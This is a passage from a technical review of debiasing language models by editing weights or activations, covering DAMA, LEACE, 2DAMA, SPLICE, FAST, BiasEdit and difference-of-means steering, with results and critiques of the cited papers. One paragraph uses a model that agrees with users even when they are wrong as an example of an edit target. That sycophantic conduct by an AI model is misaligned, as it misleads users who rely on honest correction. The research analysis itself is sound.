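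The word probabilities that Limisiewicz and colleagues report support this reading. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39% to 5%, while "he" rose from 4% to 5%. The two pronouns are now equally likely, but the model rarely starts the clause with either. After "The boy stayed up because", which contains no stereotype to correct, "he" fell from 54% to 9%, and "of" became the most likely next word.

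These examples also show a weakness in the regression. It uses the difference between two probabilities, so a_s and a_f both shrink whenever the model uses fewer pronouns, even if the ratio of "he" to "she" stays the same. This may explain part of their fall.

The factual coefficient fell by 88%, even though the researchers had excluded every profession with a definite factual gender from the data for the edit, hoping that the subspace would capture only stereotypes. For a word that means a woman and has no stereotype score, the regression predicts that "she" leads "he" by 25 points before the edit and by 4 points after it.

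Both coefficients also fell in the larger LLaMA models, but by less. The edit left 55% of the stereotype coefficient and 63% of the factual one at 13 billion parameters, 40% and 50% at 30 billion, and 74% and 79% at 65 billion. The near-total removal in LLaMA 7B may be unusual even for a model of that size. When the same group later applied DAMA to Llama 2 7B, the next version of the model, 62% of the stereotype coefficient remained.

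The edit had small side effects on ability in LLaMA 7B, where perplexity rose by about a tenth and scores on question-answering tests fell by a point or less, or rose slightly. The side effects were larger at 65 billion parameters, where the edit removed 2,048 of 8,192 dimensions in each of 20 layers. Accuracy on ARC, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 67.7% on the easier set and from 44.5% to 40.5% on the harder one. That is a large loss for reducing the stereotype coefficient by a quarter. Perplexity hardly changed (19.5 to 20.1), so it would have given little sign of the loss. The paper's conclusion that the edit leaves performance "almost unaffected" is more accurate for the smaller models.

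MEMIT had almost no effect here. The researchers had used it to make the model predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each training prompt. They suggest that it changed the output only for those particular keys, and so didn't generalise to new professions or other tests. This fits how MEMIT works, and it suggests that applying a fact-insertion method to a list of stereotypes isn't enough to debias a model.

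LoRA had the best StereoSet score and a much better ICAT score than DAMA (66.0 against 58.5). It also separated facts from stereotypes better than DAMA did, keeping 82% of the factual coefficient while reducing the stereotype coefficient to 61%. But it nearly doubled the model's perplexity, so few people would want to use the resulting model.

### Erasing a concept with a guarantee

DAMA requires choosing in advance how many dimensions to remove, with no guarantee that they contain the whole signal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) solved both problems for the linear case. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, takes a set of vectors with labels, such as the gender of the person each vector describes. It makes the smallest change to the vectors that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the label better than a constant guess.

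The method rests on an equivalence that Belrose and colleagues proved. Linear classifiers are useless in this sense exactly when every labelled group has the same average vector, which is the same as zero covariance between the vectors and the labels. An eraser therefore only has to remove the directions that covary with the label. For a vector x with mean μ, the formula is

r(x) = x − M⁻¹QM(x − μ)

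The matrix M whitens the data, meaning it rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q picks out the part that covaries with the label, and M⁻¹ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction.

Suppose the vectors have mean zero and two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 4 and 1, and the label covaries with them along (1, 1). An ordinary projection would turn the vector (2, 0) into (1, −1). LEACE first divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so the vector becomes (1, 0) and the label's direction becomes (0.5, 1). The part of (1, 0) along this direction is (0.2, 0.4). LEACE scales this part back to (0.4, 0.4) and subtracts it from the original vector, which leaves (1.6, −0.4). Both methods erase the label, but the average squared change over the whole dataset is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for the ordinary projection.

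The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear way of recovering a concept without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. The guarantee has limits even in the linear case, because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, groups with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. If the scores are −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 0, 0 and 0 in the other, both averages are zero, yet a member of the first group ranks below a member of the second in two comparisons out of three.

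An experiment with BERT shows that erasure can leave much of a bias in a model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession, combined over all professions. Erasure lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors.

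### Trying to keep factual gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) followed their DAMA with 2DAMA, which directly addresses the loss of factual gender. They first replaced PLS with LEACE, so that the data determine how many dimensions to remove. They then added a second set of prompts, with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", to identify the signal that the edit should keep.

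They support the method with a theorem about when erasing one signal leaves another intact. Let X be the layer's output, Z_b the stereotype signal and Z_f the factual gender signal. They assume that Z_b and Z_f are independent given X, and that the two signals covary with X along orthogonal subspaces. They claim that, under these assumptions, erasing Z_b with LEACE leaves the covariance between X and Z_f unchanged. They add that conditional independence is a strong assumption and "unlikely to hold" for the signals in a real model.

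Right angles between the original subspaces are also not enough for the theorem to hold. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that the two subspaces have to be at right angles after whitening. The proof in *Dual Debiasing* treats whitening as a rotation, which preserves angles, but whitening generally stretches some directions more than others. In the example above, suppose that factual gender covaries with the vectors along (1, −1), at right angles to the stereotype's (1, 1). Whitening turns these directions into (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1), which are not at right angles, so LEACE changes the covariance with factual gender from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4).

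The proof never uses conditional independence, so that assumption may matter less than the authors thought. The result instead requires that the best linear predictions of the stereotype and of factual gender from X be uncorrelated. That is also hard to believe, because both signals help the model choose between "he" and "she".

In practice, Limisiewicz and colleagues give up the guarantee and use a threshold t to choose which of the dimensions that LEACE would erase to keep. They compare how strongly each dimension varies with the stereotype and with factual gender. The main text states the rule backwards. It describes erasing the dimensions that vary t times more with factual gender than with the stereotype, which would remove the factual information they want to protect. A figure caption gives the opposite rule, which keeps a dimension if its stereotype signal is below the threshold, and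 the results agree with the caption.

With t = 0.05, the edit keeps a dimension only if its stereotype signal is less than a twentieth of its factual signal. If a dimension's factual signal is 0.10, the edit keeps it when its stereotype signal is 0.002 but removes it when that signal is 0.02, even though the factual signal is still five times stronger. Raising t preserves more factual gender information but also leaves more of the stereotype in place.

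The sorting shows that in Llama 2 13B, factual gender is concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype is spread thinly over hundreds. In each of the 12 edited layers, the method erased between 304 and 782 dimensions and spared between 12 and 22. It removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which it was designed to protect.

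The table gives the share of each pronoun-choice regression coefficient that remained after each of three versions of the edit.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype coefficient kept | Factual coefficient kept | WinoBias gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 62% | 66% | 33.6 → 27.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA with LEACE | 50% | 55% | 33.6 → 22.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 55% | 60% | 33.6 → 22.9 |
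| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 41% | 50% | 35.0 → 26.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 40% | 49% | 35.0 → 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 49% | 64% | 35.0 → 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 26% | 27% | 36.8 → 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 32% | 47% | 36.8 → 18.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 53% | 63% | 36.8 → 18.7 |

In Llama 3 8B, DAMA lowered the stereotype coefficient from 0.262 to 0.069 and the factual gender coefficient from 0.333 to 0.090. It reduced both by nearly the same factor, to 26% and 27% of their original values. It also raised the model's general lean towards "he" from 0.082 to 0.144. With 2DAMA, the coefficients were 0.140 and 0.209, or 53% and 63% of their original values. The model kept more than twice as much factual gender information as with DAMA, but also twice as much of the stereotype.

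Much of the improvement therefore comes from making a weaker edit. In this model, replacing PLS with LEACE, without protecting factual gender, left 15 percentage points more of the factual coefficient than of the stereotype coefficient. 2DAMA, which adds that protection, left only 10 points more. The protection helped in Llama 2 13B, where it widened the gap from 9 points to 15, but it had almost no effect in Llama 2 7B.

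The measures of bias again give conflicting results. Of the three edits to Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA left the most stereotyping as measured by the regression, but the smallest gap on WinoBias. The ranking of the three edits reverses depending on which measure is used.

### How separable the two signals are

The edits may have failed to spare factual gender because of their own flaws, or because the model uses the same mechanisms for factual and stereotypical gender. There is evidence for each explanation.

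Holstege and colleagues designed an eraser, SPLICE, that removes the same directions as LEACE but also keeps the covariance with a chosen second signal exactly the same. This is possible as long as the two signals don't share a direction outright. They tested SPLICE on the same list of professions, but applied it to last-layer activations instead of MLP weights. They also replaced the difference between the two pronoun probabilities with the logarithm of their ratio, which avoids distortion when a model uses fewer pronouns.

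They measured how many times larger the odds of "he" over "she" become when a profession's score rises by one point, so a value of 1 means no effect. In the original Llama 3 8B, the value was 3.98 for the stereotype and 19.02 for factual gender. LEACE lowered these to 0.88 and 7.68, and SPLICE to 0.82 and 13.43. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE lowered the stereotype value from 3.59 to 0.79 but raised the factual gender value from 15.71 to 24.27.

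So an edit at the last layer can remove nearly all of the stereotype from the model's choice of pronoun and keep most of the factual signal. The edit weakened the factual signal in one model and strengthened it in two, and it slightly reversed the stereotype in all three. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. An edit at the last layer can't affect how earlier layers use a stereotype, and those layers do nearly all of the model's computation.

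*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides evidence that models use shared machinery for factual and stereotypical gender. It compared the circuits that Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B use for prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't" and prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". A circuit here is the smallest set of connections between components that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most important for gender bias made the models much worse at predicting factual gender, which some bias benchmarks registered as an improvement.

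These findings are compatible. One set of neurons can carry two signals along different directions, so switching the neurons off destroys both, while a well-chosen projection might separate them. *GKnow* does rule out stereotypes having their own components that an editor could find and disable. To preserve the knowledge stored alongside a stereotype, the editor has to identify it before the edit and measure it afterwards. DAMA's developers could do this for factual gender because they had scores for it, but those scores wouldn't have revealed damage to knowledge they hadn't thought to test.

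### Translation, and edits that cross languages

Factual gender matters more in languages that mark it on many words. A translator from English into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor", and should use the feminine form if the English sentence later refers to the doctor as "she". Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this with ALMA-R, a translation model built on Llama 2 13B, using prompts in which the next German or Czech word reveals a gender, such as the article before a profession.

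The main test, WinoMT, checks whether the translated profession has the right gender. It measures a stereotype gap, which is the difference in performance between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it, and a gender gap, which is the difference between male and female characters. For German, 2DAMA lowered the stereotype gap from 30.5 to 22.6 points and hardly changed the gender gap (3.7 to 3.3). For Czech, it lowered the stereotype gap from 26.3 to 18.0, but the gender gap grew from 2.1 to 14.6, to the disadvantage of female characters.

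Raising the threshold t to 1, which protects more factual gender, reduced the Czech gap between men and women to 7.2 but raised the stereotype gap back to 22.4. In German, the same change produced a gap of 10.1 points in favour of women. The loss of factual gender may explain the Czech result, since a model that is less sensitive to "she" in the source has to use some default form. The researchers don't test this explanation.

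Translation into English hardly changed, but translation out of English got somewhat worse with 2DAMA. On chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, the score for English to German fell from 58.1 to 54.8, and for English to Czech from 53.8 to 49.9.

An edit made with prompts in one language also reduces gender stereotyping in others. German prompts lowered the stereotype gap in Czech from 26.3 to 15.1, slightly more than Czech prompts did. They also lowered it in Russian from 10.2 to 4.0, although the researchers used no Russian prompts. English prompts helped less, lowering the gap from 30.5 to 28.5 in German and from 26.3 to 21.2 in Czech. The exact sizes are uncertain, because two tables in the paper give 22.6 and 14.4 for what seems to be the same German edit. Still, the gap fell for every combination of prompt language and test language, which is good evidence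 that several languages partly share the model's representation of gender stereotypes.

The edits can also do harm in other languages. The German prompts that helped Czech so much raised the Czech gap between men and women from 2.1 to 21.6, and every edit widened that gap in Russian, from 25.7 to more than 31. The edits also target stereotypes drawn from an English list of professions, and a profession associated with men in English may be associated with women elsewhere. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that women make up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but 36% in the United States.

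## Editing individual stereotypes

DAMA removes part of every output of a layer, so it weakens factual information about gender along with the stereotype. FAST and BiasEdit instead work from pairs of specific statements. They treat a stereotype as a set of separate associations that an editor can correct one by one, much as ROME changes where a model says a tower is. If this works, a model could stop assuming that mothers look after the children and still know that mothers give birth to them.

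### How FAST corrects an association

*Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAST (Fairness-Stamp), and *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account. Chen and colleagues write each stereotype as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (mom, is more likely to, take care of the child). Researchers who edit facts use the same form, and Chen and colleagues assume that models store stereotypes and facts in similar ways.

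FAST begins by looking for a "decisive layer". The search resembles causal tracing, but it swaps the social group where causal tracing adds noise.

1. In the biased run, the model receives "Mom is more likely to", and the researchers record its internal vectors and the probability of "take care of the child".
2. In the counterfactual run, they replace "Mom" with "Dad", and the probability falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep "Dad" but put back one layer's vectors from the biased run, and measure how much of the probability returns.

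If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.24 (invented figures), the layer has an effect of 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, out of a possible 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The decisive layer is the one with the largest average effect over all the stereotypes.

The layer with the largest effect was the last one in BERT and GPT2-XL, and the first in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama-2. As in the earlier tracing studies, a large effect at either end of the network is weak evidence of where the stereotype is stored. The layer with the largest effect also varied between stereotypes, though FAST uses one layer for all of them. In BERT, it was the last layer for 70% of the gender items from StereoSet but only 51% of those from WinoBias.

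Chen and colleagues checked their choice of layer in BERT by applying the method at every layer, a comparison that the developers of DAMA and BiasEdit don't report. Editing the last layer worked best. Edits at layers 1 to 5 hardly reduced the bias, and edits at layers 6 to 10 reduced it but also changed many of the model's answers about true differences between groups. This supports editing BERT at the last layer, though a successful edit is weak evidence that the stereotypes are stored there.

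At the decisive layer, FAST leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network, the "stamp", beside the MLP:

FF′(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V + f(x · K′ᵀ) · V′

The first term is the original layer, and K′ and V′ are new matrices. On the key-value reading, the stamp adds 1,024 memories to BERT's layer, and their values correct the layer's output. This increases the number of weights in the model by about 1%.

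Training adjusts only the stamp, and minimises

L = L_e + α·L_s1 + β·L_s2

L_e is the average gap |P(k) − P(k′)| between the probabilities of a stereotyped statement k and its counterpart k′. L_s1 penalises changes to the model's full distribution of predictions for the same prompts, and L_s2 does this for simple prompts like "Mom is ___". Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Chen and colleagues set α to 40 and β to 0.1. They also put random openings such as "My father told me that" before the prompts so that the stamp doesn't fit one wording too closely.

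The penalties matter because L_e can shrink without any change in the model's preference. If the stereotyped statement has a probability of 0.03 and the other has 0.02, the gap is 0.01. If the edit makes both a hundred times less likely, the gap falls to 0.0001, but the stereotype is still 1.5 times as likely as the alternative. When Chen and colleagues trained the stamp for BERT with L_e alone, the stereotype score for gender went from 60.3 to 47.9, close to the ideal of 50, but the language-modelling score fell from 84.2 to 66.7. Adding L_s1 raised the language-modelling score to 86.9.

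### Testing whether true statements survive

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark to check whether an edit preserves true statements about groups. They called it BiasKE in the first paper and BiaScope in the second. They collected stereotypes about gender, race and religion from six datasets, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and used GPT-4 to write two more sets of sentences.

One set rewords the stereotypes, for example changing "Mom is more likely to take care of the child" to "Mom is more likely to raise the child." It gives a paraphrase stereotype score, which is also ideally 50. The other set contains statements that the edit should not affect, such as "Daughters inherit an X chromosome from each parent." The retention score (called the differentiation score in the first paper) is the percentage of these statements on which the edited model makes the same prediction as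 the original. The original model therefore scores 100, even if some of its answers are wrong.

The table gives results for gender in BERT. CDA (counterfactual data augmentation) trains the model further on text with the genders swapped. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly projects out whatever a linear classifier can use to predict gender. MABEL is another training method aimed at gender bias.

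| BERT, gender | Stereotype score (StereoSet) | Paraphrase stereotype score | Retention score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3 | 59.2 | 100 | 84.2 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 57.6 | 75.0 | 83.1 |
| INLP | 56.7 | 54.2 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| MABEL | 56.3 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| ROME | 60.0 | 58.1 | 97.2 | 84.5 |
| MEMIT | 59.6 | 58.1 | 93.8 | 84.1 |
| Further training of the decisive layer | 48.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 | 62.4 |
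| FAST | 51.2 | 50.8 | 95.8 | 86.3 |

FAST comes closest to 50 on both measures of bias, and only ROME retains more. ROME and MEMIT hardly change the stereotype score, and MEMIT also failed in LLaMA.

The comparison favours FAST, though, because the stereotypes it corrected came from the same collection as the test items, while CDA and MABEL learn from other text. FAST's score of 51.2 therefore shows mainly that it can equalise the pairs it was given. The paraphrase score is better evidence that its edits generalise, but many of the rewordings are very close to the originals.

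The fairest comparison for FAST is further training of the decisive layer on the same data and with the same losses. This training also removed the preference for stereotypes, but it changed the model's answers to nearly half of the true statements. FAST's advantage over it is that FAST protects other knowledge, probably because it keeps the original weights fixed.

The retention test also seems to be very small. Every retention score in the table is a multiple of 1/48, or an average of such multiples over three runs, which suggests a set of 48 statements. FAST's 95.8% would then be 46 unchanged answers, and one more changed answer would lower the score by about two points. Some of Chen and colleagues' other retention scores for gender in BERT fit a set of 42 instead.

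FAST worked less well on larger models. In Llama-2 7B, the StereoSet score for gender fell from 66.3 to 55.7 and the retention score was 78.6, so the edit changed more than a fifth of the answers it should have left alone. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the stereotype score fell from 70.4 to 61.0, and the language-modelling score fell by 9 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models store knowledge in a more complex form that simple edits can't easily alter.

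Choosing which statements an edit should protect is a harder problem. BiaScope's examples of true statements include "Females tend to live longer" and the claim that white people have a higher rate of lactose tolerance than black people. Its examples of stereotypes include the claim that women spend more time with their families. All three are claims about averages, and the third may well be true in many countries, so truth alone can't explain why an edit should preserve the first two and neutralise the third. Five annotators helped make this distinction by checking that each statement in the retention set was reasonable common knowledge and free of bias.

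Correcting associations individually also requires a list of them. Chen and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets and acknowledge that maintaining a comprehensive list would take a lot of time and labour. DAMA needs a list of professions too, but its projection acts on every input, whereas FAST depends on its stamp generalising from the listed pairs.

### How BiasEdit learns to make edits

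FAST trains a new component to correct a collection of stereotypes, whereas BiasEdit trains small editor networks that produce a weight change for any pairs they receive. Xu and colleagues based BiasEdit on earlier editors that changed facts, and applied it to the last MLP matrix in a few of the model's upper blocks.

For a StereoSet item, the method takes the stereotyped sentence, its anti-stereotyped counterpart and the meaningless version. It computes a debiasing loss from the first two:

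L_d = KL(P(x_stereo) ‖ P(x_anti)) + KL(P(x_anti) ‖ P(x_stereo))

Here P is the prediction of the edited model. The loss is symmetric, so it treats a preference for the anti-stereotyped sentence as equally undesirable. A second loss covers the meaningless sentence:

L_r = KL(P_before(x_meaningless) ‖ P_after(x_meaningless))

This retention loss penalises any change in the prediction for that sentence. The total loss is L_d + λL_r, and Xu and colleagues chose λ from values between 1 and 5.

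The earlier item "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" used invented probabilities of p = 0.03 for "soft" and q = 0.02 for "determined". Xu and colleagues define P as a single number for each sentence, but KL divergence normally compares whole distributions, so their formula leaves some details open. On the simplest reading, the two terms are p·log(p/q) and q·log(q/p), which add up to (p − q)·log(p/q). With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.01 × 0.405, or about 0.004. It falls to zero if the edit makes both probabilities 0.025.

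BiasEdit first computes the gradient of L_d, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then feeds the gradient to an editor network, which returns a change to add to the weight matrix, whereas ordinary training would take a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The editor has learned from 3,134 other StereoSet items to produce changes that equalise the pair without disturbing the meaningless sentence. Training the gender editors for Mistral-7B took about five hours on one graphics processor.

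### What BiasEdit achieved and what it cost

The table gives the stereotype scores before and after BiasEdit, with the change in the language-modelling score for the gender items. It also gives accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, averaged over six edited versions of each model.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language modelling (gender items) | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
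| GPT2-medium | 65.58 → 49.42 | 61.63 → 56.34 | 62.57 → 53.55 | −8.82 | 55.00 → 55.40 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.25 → 48.59 | 64.21 → 55.86 | 62.39 → 47.36 | −4.78 | 62.00 → 61.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.19 → 46.24 | 64.97 → 51.46 | 56.09 → 50.42 | −8.81 | 64.25 → 62.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.25 → 49.18 | 65.01 → 53.51 | 60.87 → 51.13 | −13.42 | 70.00 → 65.18 |

BiasEdit greatly lowers the stereotype score. On Llama3-8B, none of the three baselines that Xu and colleagues ran brought the gender score below 65. But BiasEdit also lowered the language-modelling score by 13.42 points, while two of the baselines lowered it by less than 1.5.

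The Llama3-8B result doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' description of the effect on language modelling as "little to no impact". The model's language-modelling score on the gender items fell from 95.81 to 82.39, which means it rated a meaningless word as more likely than a meaningful one in about 18% of comparisons, up from about 4% before the edit. Its BoolQ accuracy fell by nearly 5 points. The description fits other results better, since Llama3-8B lost only 1.9 points on a science test and 0.1 on a test of everyday reasoning, and Gemma-2B lost less than a point on all three tests.

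The combined ICAT score would hide this cost, since for gender in Llama3-8B it rises from 53 to 81.

The stereotype score can be misleading on its own. When GPT2-medium was edited without the retention loss, it scored 52.55 for gender, close to unbiased, but its language-modelling score fell by 52.36 points, from 93.39 to about 41, which means it preferred meaningless sentences to meaningful ones more often than not. Gemma-2B scored 50.81, and its language-modelling score fell by 29.31 points. The retention loss prevents most of this damage. It may leave some because it applies only to the meaningless sentence, so an edit can still make "soft" and "determined" less likely than "fish".

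The scores also depend on how Xu and colleagues ran the test. They trained the editor without the test items, but at test time the editor receives a batch of test pairs and changes the model's weights in response, and the stereotype score comes from those same pairs. The figures in the table are averages over many such edits, each starting from the original model. They measure efficacy, and show that the editor can equalise new pairs that it is given. They don't show that an edited model treats other pairs more evenly, which users of an "off-the-shelf" debiased model would need. The results on CrowS-Pairs have the same limitation, but they show that an editor trained on StereoSet works on pairs from another dataset, with Llama3-8B's gender score falling from 62.50 to 52.39.

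A test with synonyms comes closer to measuring generality. Xu and colleagues replaced the attribute words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. For gender, the unedited models were already near 50:

| Model | Gender, synonyms | Race, synonyms | Religion, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 52.53 → 52.53 | 53.71 → 48.53 | 64.30 → 55.82 |
| Gemma-2B | 51.79 → 51.84 | 54.39 → 50.29 | 58.89 → 54.76 |
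| Mistral-7B | 48.20 → 58.17 | 52.92 → 49.46 | 53.54 → 58.17 |
| Llama3-8B | 45.37 → 49.19 | 58.79 → 53.51 | 58.17 → 51.14 |

Mistral's gender score moved from 48.20, slightly on the anti-stereotyped side, to 58.17, so on this test the edit gave the model a stereotype it hadn't shown before. Its religion score also moved further from 50. The gender scores of GPT2-medium and Gemma-2B hardly changed. Race is the only category in which every model's score moved closer to 50.

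These figures show signs of copying errors. The edited scores for Llama3-8B are within 0.01 of those in the main test, even though the two tests use different words, and the figure 58.17 appears three times in the table. Without the Llama3-8B row, the edit brought the score closer to 50 in only five of nine cases, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the method works "in most cases" is weakly supported.

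Replacing words with synonyms lowered the gender score of the unedited Llama3-8B from 72.25 to 45.37, a larger change than the edit achieved in the main test. Some of the synonyms may have been unnatural in context. If that does not explain the drop, the preference that StereoSet detects must depend heavily on particular words. This would fit the view that a stereotype is a set of separate associations, but the set would be very long, and correcting "soft" might do little about its synonyms.

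Xu and colleagues also swapped the genders, so that "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" became "Boys tend to be more soft than girls", and report that BiasEdit still reduced the bias. They evaluated the method only on sentences with labelled options and acknowledge that testing generated text would be more appropriate for chat models.

### What the corrected answer should be

A stereotype has no single replacement like "Rome", so the editor has to choose a target, and there are at least three candidates.

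Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.45, "he" 0.05 and "they" 0.02 after "The nurse said that" (invented figures). If the target is equal probabilities, the edit should bring "she" and "he" to 0.25 each. If the target is the real-world frequency, nothing needs correcting, because the model's nine-to-one ratio matches US labour statistics. If the target is a neutral answer, the edit should move most of the probability to "they".

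Each choice has drawbacks. Equal probabilities make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Frequencies vary from country to country, and using them leaves the model predicting that a nurse is a woman. A neutral answer can leave out the nurse's gender even when the text reveals it, unless the edit applies only to text that doesn't.

FAST and BiasEdit are both designed to make the two sentences in a pair equally probable. This is easiest to defend when the sentences differ only in the group, as with "he" and "she". In the StereoSet item, BiasEdit equalises the probabilities of "soft" and "determined", which are words with different frequencies. If a model made "soft" 1.5 times as likely as "determined" for both girls and boys, it would have no stereotype on this point, but BiasEdit would still change it. A better target might be for the ratio to stay the same when "girls" and "boys" are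 swapped.

Equality is also the wrong target when groups differ in a relevant way. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies only to men. They also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a model that judges harm should treat the two differently. Their benchmark of 16,000 questions separates those that depend on facts, values and associations, because each kind needs a different remedy. After testing ten models, they conclude that recognising such differences is a distinct part of fairness, and that existing ways of reducing bias may make models worse at it.

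*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise these differences but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone equally. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved their performance on four benchmarks. If this explanation is right, an edit that pushes a model further towards equal treatment could strengthen a rule it already overuses.

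Factual edits have a milder version of the problem. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that a factual edit often doesn't determine what the model should believe afterwards. If a model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it still doesn't know where the prime minister lives now. They call this the problem of many possible worlds, and say that it arises for many edits of the form "it is not the case that X". They discuss facts rather than stereotypes, but a debiasing edit has much the same form, since it rejects an association without specifying a replacement.

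Other problems that Hase and colleagues describe also apply to editing stereotypes. Some claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have one correct label, and "girls are softer than boys" is at least as vague. Hase and colleagues think a model should respond to such claims by disputing that they are simply true or false. Annotators may also disagree so sharply that an average represents nobody's view.

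The remaining problem is that a model can express confidence in two ways, and an edit to one may not affect the other. It can give an answer a probability of 80%, or it can write that it is 80% sure. FAST and BiasEdit change probabilities, so a model edited with either could give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" and still write, when asked, that nursing suits women better.

To define a correct answer, Hase and colleagues trained a model on artificial text in which they had fixed how facts depend on one another, such as how a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They could then calculate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give related claims after an edit, and they found that the edited models' probabilities consistently differed from these. Nobody has comparable rules for how confident a model should be that a girl is soft or a nurse is a woman,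 so someone editing stereotypes can't calculate the right answer this way.

The same choice arises for any disposition, because a disposition covers many inputs that call for different responses. Suppose an editor wants a model to be less inclined to agree with its users. Making agreement and disagreement equally likely would be a poor target, since the model should agree with users who are right. If the model agreed as often as users are right, its overall rate would be correct, but it could still agree with users who are wrong. If it gave neutral answers, it would be useless to anyone who wanted to know whether they had made a mistake. The editor has to specify how agreement should depend on what the user says, and a pair of sentences with a single preferred ratio can't express that.

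## Removing or adding a direction in activations

DAMA, FAST and BiasEdit change what particular layers compute. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and changes the model's activations while it runs. It fits a different view of dispositions, in which the association between nurses and women, for example, is a direction in activation space. The further a token's vector lies along that direction, the more likely the model is to produce "she", so an editor only has to move the vector. If the association is instead like an entry in one MLP layer's memory, an editor should find that layer and correct the entry.

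A direction can be present in many layers because every layer adds to the same running total for each token, called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A signal about a job applicant's gender could enter at layer 3 and still be there at layer 30, so it may not make sense to ask which layer contains it.

### How to compute a direction and apply it

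The usual recipe is a difference of means. An editor collects two sets of inputs that differ mainly in one attribute, such as job applications with men's names and the same applications with women's names. She runs the model on both sets and averages the activations at one layer, which gives two vectors, m₁ and m₂. The direction is

u = (m₁ − m₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

where dividing by the length makes u one unit long. She can then change any activation h in one of three ways:

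- Addition: h′ = h + αu, where α sets the strength and can be negative.
- Removal: h′ = h − (h · u)u, which sets the position along u to zero. DAMA writes this kind of projection into the weights.
- Centring: h′ = h − (h · u − b)u, which sets the position along u to b, the midpoint between the two groups.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (10, 5) for men and (7, 1) for women (invented figures). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The men's average lies 10 units along u and the women's lies 5, so b, the midpoint, is 7.5.

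| | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (10, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Addition with α = −5 | (7, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Removal | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Centring | (8.5, 3) | (8.5, 3) |

Addition moves both averages by the same amount, so the men's average ends up where the women's used to be, but the groups are still 5 units apart. Addition is useful for making a model more or less sycophantic, but not for making it treat men and women alike. Removal and centring both bring the averages together. Removal leaves them at (4, −3), some way from where either group started, while centring leaves them halfway between their starting points.

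A steering edit takes effect only while the code that applies it is running. An operator can switch it off for a single request, change its strength, or compare the result with the original model. But anyone who obtains the weights gets the model without the edit, whereas an edit to the weights is included in every copy of them. Steering with a difference of means needs no training and little computation. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, removing one direction from one activation takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with over 400 million to run one layer on the same token.

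### Neutralising race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this kind of edit on a hiring task. They told a model to act as a screening agent, gave it one of 111 real résumés from IT workers, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They ran each résumé several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

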